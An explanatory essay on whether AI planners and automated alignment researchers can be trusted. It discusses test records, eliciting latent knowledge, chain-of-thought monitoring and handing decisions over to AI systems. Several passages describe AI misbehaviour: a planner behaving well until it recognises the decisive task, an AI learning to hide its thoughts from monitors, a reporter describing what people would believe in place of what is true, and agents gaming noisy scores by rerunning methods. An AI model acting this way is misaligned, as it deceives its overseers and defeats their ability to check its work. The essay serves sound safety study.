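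People usually judge the work and its maker together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the example of a detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi. She believes it partly because she doubts the suspect could invent such a good one. Suppose innocent people can give an alibi like this 80% of the time and guilty people only 10%. Hearing it multiplies the odds of innocence by 8, or 3 bits of evidence. If the suspect were a superintelligence that, when guilty, could also give such an alibi 80% of the time, hearing it would provide no evidence.

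### A branch for every surprise

Soares had another reason for thinking that overseers would end up judging a mind. In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a hard task in a complicated world, because the plan would need a separate branch for every possible surprise.

Suppose the government measures the cooling once a week, and each reading can be lower than expected, about as expected, or higher. After a year there are 3^52 possible sequences of readings, or about 6 × 10^24. Storing a separate instruction for each would be impossible, and working them all out would be harder still. Some surprises force scientists to rethink their theories, and the planner would have to do that rethinking in advance for every such surprise that might happen.

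Writing "do the experiment and think about the result" is much easier than writing out what to do after every possible result. Soares calls whoever does the thinking a reasoner, and he describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans. He concluded that asking an oracle for a plan that depends on such results can end in four ways. The oracle can report that it found no plan, or it can run out of time and memory, and in both cases it is useless. It can propose a plan that relies on running a reasoner during execution, in which case people have to know whether that reasoner is safe. Or it can ask for each new observation and reply with the next action, which people probably won't understand on its own. The oracle is then effectively in charge, so people have to know whether it is safe.

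An oracle that proposes a reasoner has to explain how to build one. Soares thought the plan would probably use an existing AI system that had learned to reason during long training, and whose goals would be hard to identify. He doubted that the oracle would describe a tidy design whose goals anyone could read, since people don't know how to build minds like that.

A plan can handle many surprises without a reasoner, though. A thermostat follows one rule for every possible sequence of temperatures. A cooling plan could use a similar rule, with the government releasing 5% more particles the next year if the past year's cooling was below target and 5% fewer if it was above. This rule covers all 6 × 10^24 sequences, and engineers could study it beforehand. But it wouldn't cover what to do if a neighbouring country closed its airspace.

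The reasoner can also be a person. If one step is to call the foreign minister when a neighbour objects, the plan relies on someone the government already has some reason to trust. Soares's argument is most worrying when handling the surprises requires better or faster thinking than people can manage.

### Could a book beat Magnus Carlsen?

Soares illustrated his argument with chess. An oracle can't tell a player all their moves before the game starts, because the opponent has too many possible replies. Others in the discussion asked whether it could write a book of ordinary length that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

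One approach was to fill the book with sequences in which Carlsen's replies are easy to predict. A participant searched a database of games and found an opening in which Black's first six replies had probabilities of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%. The chance of all six is about 20%. Even if every reply were 98% predictable, a 40-move sequence would go as planned only 45% of the time. The person who suggested this approach agreed that it wouldn't work.

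He still thought a book might teach chess far better than existing ones do. Players already use concepts such as "pressure" and "development" to understand positions, and an oracle might find a hundred more just as useful. The other participant replied that beginners would still overlook captures and that learning is limited by the learner as well as the book, but he became less sure when someone mentioned research on machine teaching, in which carefully chosen examples can make learning much faster.

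Soares then conceded that he had oversimplified and that chess plans might be compressible without a full reasoner. He had already said that finding a cure for cancer might not require a reasoner either, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough. But he knew of no pivotal act that seemed that easy. He still maintained that an AI isn't safe just because it only writes plans, since people have to ask how it compressed the plan and why following it would turn out well.

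The chess book's reader does the thinking during the game, but with concepts that the oracle chose. A beginner couldn't tell from reading the book whether one of them was subtly wrong, though he could play a hundred games and see how often he won. A handbook for running the world's climate could also contain a bad concept, but its readers would have no practice games in which to test it.

### What a clean record is worth

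Suppose the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the planner has harmful aims of its own. It gives the planner 500 tasks whose results people can check, and the planner does well on all of them, as a planner without such aims certainly would. How much this should reassure the government depends on how likely a planner with harmful aims would have been to do badly on at least one task.

| Chance of giving itself away on each task | Chance of a clean record anyway | Chance of harmful aims, given the clean record |
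|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.07% |

A planner that can always tell a test from the decisive task belongs in the first row. It can behave well until the decisive task arrives, so even a million tests wouldn't help the government judge whether to trust it. Soares expects something close to this from any AI clever enough for a pivotal act, because it would probably also be clever enough to notice when it isn't being tested.

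One person replied to Soares that what an AI knows depends on what it has learned, so developers could raise it in a simulated world rich enough to test its character but with no sign of a world outside. Another person worried that an AI might behave well towards simulated people but not real ones. The cooling project would also have a practical problem, because a planner can't predict how real governments will react if it has never heard of them.

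The government could instead give the planner real decisions that gradually become more important, but whose failure the government could still survive. Because the decisions would be real, a planner with harmful aims might sometimes be tempted to act early. But the first critical try would still be more important than anything before it, and the planner could probably recognise it.

A planner without harmful aims may also fail when it moves on to tasks that nobody can check. Carlsmith suggests that developers study this by training an AI on easy problems, testing it on harder ones that people can still check, and using the result to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can check. To test forecasting, they could train a model only on information from before a certain date and have it predict what happened next. The government would learn something useful about the planner's political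 judgment this way, although no past event closely resembles a program to cool the planet.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out the gap in this method. Suppose people want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether other AI systems are honest. They train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and it becomes very good at that. If those tests don't measure honesty, its record is little evidence of how well it will design the experiments. Measuring how well the skill carries over would require marking the AI's work on the real task, which nobody can do. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward: a theory that can predict how well AI skills carry over, or better methods for marking the real task.

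### Asking the planner what it expects

A planner that has worked out the consequences of its plan may know of a problem that reviewers have missed. The government would then only need an honest answer to a question such as "Will the monsoon fail?" In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the difficulty of getting such an answer and called it the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*.

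"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. In one such sequence, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, but the AI may represent internally that the diamond is gone.

Developers could train a second system, the *reporter*, to read those calculations and answer questions about them. They would train it on cases where people know the right answers. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

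- One translates what the AI knows into words, so it answers that the diamond is gone.
- The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it answers that the diamond is safe.

The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they get the same training scores, and training could produce either one. They differ only when the camera has fooled people, which is when an honest answer matters.

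Training on cases where people were fooled at first and found out later helps. But the second reporter can adapt by predicting what better-informed people would believe, and it will still give the wrong answer when those people are fooled too. Suppose a cooling design leaves a film on the satellites' sensors that makes the planet look cooler than it is. If the planner's predictions include the film's effect, an honest reporter would mention it, while the second reporter would describe the excellent readings scientists will see.

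A simpler method is to read the planner's written reasoning. This often works today because, as Bowkis and colleagues observe, current models often state a bad intention openly in their chain of thought. One person who replied to Soares hoped that future systems would also think in words that people could monitor. Someone else answered that he could already keep approved thoughts loud in his head while quietly thinking about other things, and expected to get much better at it with a weekend's practice. An AI with a reason to hide its thoughts might learn to do the same.

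Even a perfect reporter could reveal only what the planner knows, and the planner may not know how a neighbouring country will respond to the thousandth flight.

### AI systems as safety researchers

These questions already arise in practice in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. AI companies want AI systems to do much of this work. If the systems do it badly and nobody notices, people could deploy a dangerous AI, believing it is safe.

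Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a model's score on a test. In normal science, people judge ideas by experiments and mathematics, which takes more skill but has a good track record. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people have only thought and argument to go on when they have to judge the work. Experts in these fields often disagree for generations.

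Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about having AI systems do it. Alignment experiments run at the speed of computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, as biologists do. He is more worried about the conceptual part, which includes overall strategy and much of the argument that a system is safe enough to use. His definition also covers a forecast of how other countries will react to a cooling program, because nobody can test the forecast before the government has to choose.

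He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with its help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them.

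The forum post *Automation collapse* objects that this kind of delegation may save less work than it seems to. If an AI runs the research and trains other systems, people must either try to understand afterwards what it did, which may be very hard, or have good reason to trust the whole arrangement, including the AI in charge and the methods used to judge its results. But people with good reason for that trust would already know how to build a highly capable and safe AI system. Carlsmith's plan partly avoids this difficulty because people can check the early experiments without trusting whoever ran them, but the difficulty returns when they have to rely on conclusions that no experiment can test.

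Bowkis and colleagues, who work at or with the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the research could go badly wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Some mistakes may not look like human ones. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model it is testing. Others arise when people combine results that are each correct.

Suppose people think there is an even chance that a new AI is secretly working against them, and ten AI-written papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make the results look just as good for a dangerous AI. The chance that the AI is dangerous is then about 9%.

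Human researchers have also shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible substance carried light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. They were able to correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea at little risk. People who mistakenly believe that a powerful AI is safe might discover their mistake only after the AI has done great harm.

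### Research with a score and research without one

Two experiments from 2026 show how much depends on whether people can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the first in a fellowship program at Anthropic and describe it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten faults to correct in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each one for about 30 minutes on one chip.

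A separate program scored the results on three to five tests. For each test it calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score),

and it combined the shares by taking their geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, which discouraged agents from improving one test and neglecting the others.

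The leading method for each fault also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

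Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

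Some agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from the cheating attempts. They point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for an AI that was. They also warn that the approach can't be used for faults too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them.

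In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a score. They gave the main questions of two unpublished research papers to agents that also ran on Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing conference submissions.

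The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small datasets that were handmade or synthetic. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

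The agents could have known that the papers weren't good enough. They had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. Many of the complaints matched what the authors said later. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Here, at least, AI systems were better at recognising bad work than at producing good work, as Christiano would expect.

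The experiment covered only two papers, and the authors knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches, although Kirgis and colleagues thought the papers were unmistakably poor. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

Opus 4.8 succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other, which fits Carlsmith's expectation that research is easier to automate when people can measure progress. But the experiments also differed in difficulty, since a paper worthy of a top conference is a more demanding goal than a better score for a small model. The authors rejected the bad research, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that reviewers of a cooling program wouldn't have.

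### Handing over the decisions

At some point, people might stop checking each result and let AI systems decide what to do. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers the most extreme version of this, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing strategies. Redwood mostly assumes that people have already ruled out systems that secretly work against them. Even then, the systems need good judgment on confusing questions where they get little or no feedback, and they have to keep trying to do what people want when nobody can tell whether they are.

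The hope is that imperfect first systems, if they are good enough, will make their successors wiser and more trustworthy, and that those will do the same for the next generation. Redwood Research calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose the first generation has a 1% chance of going disastrously wrong. If each new generation halves the risk, the total over any number of generations stays below 2%. If the risk remains 1% each time, the total is about 18% over twenty generations. If it doubles each time, because the systems become harder to understand faster than they become wiser, the total reaches 82% after seven generations.

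Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it would be to get into. It tentatively gives the AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they start out good enough and have a small or moderate lead, such as a month, over other projects. That estimate depends heavily on how good the systems are at the start, which people would have to judge from the same imperfect evidence from records, tests and reported reasoning.

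Redwood Research recommends handing over to systems that are barely capable enough. It suggests they shouldn't be much cleverer than the best human experts, because such systems are easier to understand and test and less likely to be secretly working against anyone. They could still work more than 30 times as fast as people. The recommendation conflicts with the reason for wanting a planner far more capable than its overseers, so the government might have to accept a less impressive cooling design from a planner it has better reason to trust.

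The government could also hand over only some decisions at first. It could let the planner manage flight schedules, where the planner has a long record and mistakes do little harm, but keep decisions about other countries for its own ministers. Redwood Research expects arrangements like this to become important well before full deference, though it thinks competition could eventually make human decisions too slow. A cooling program needs adjusting perhaps once a week, so ministers would have time to read the planner's advice and ask for a second opinion. But a week might not be long enough for them to find out why the planner wanted to move the flights 300 kilometres south.
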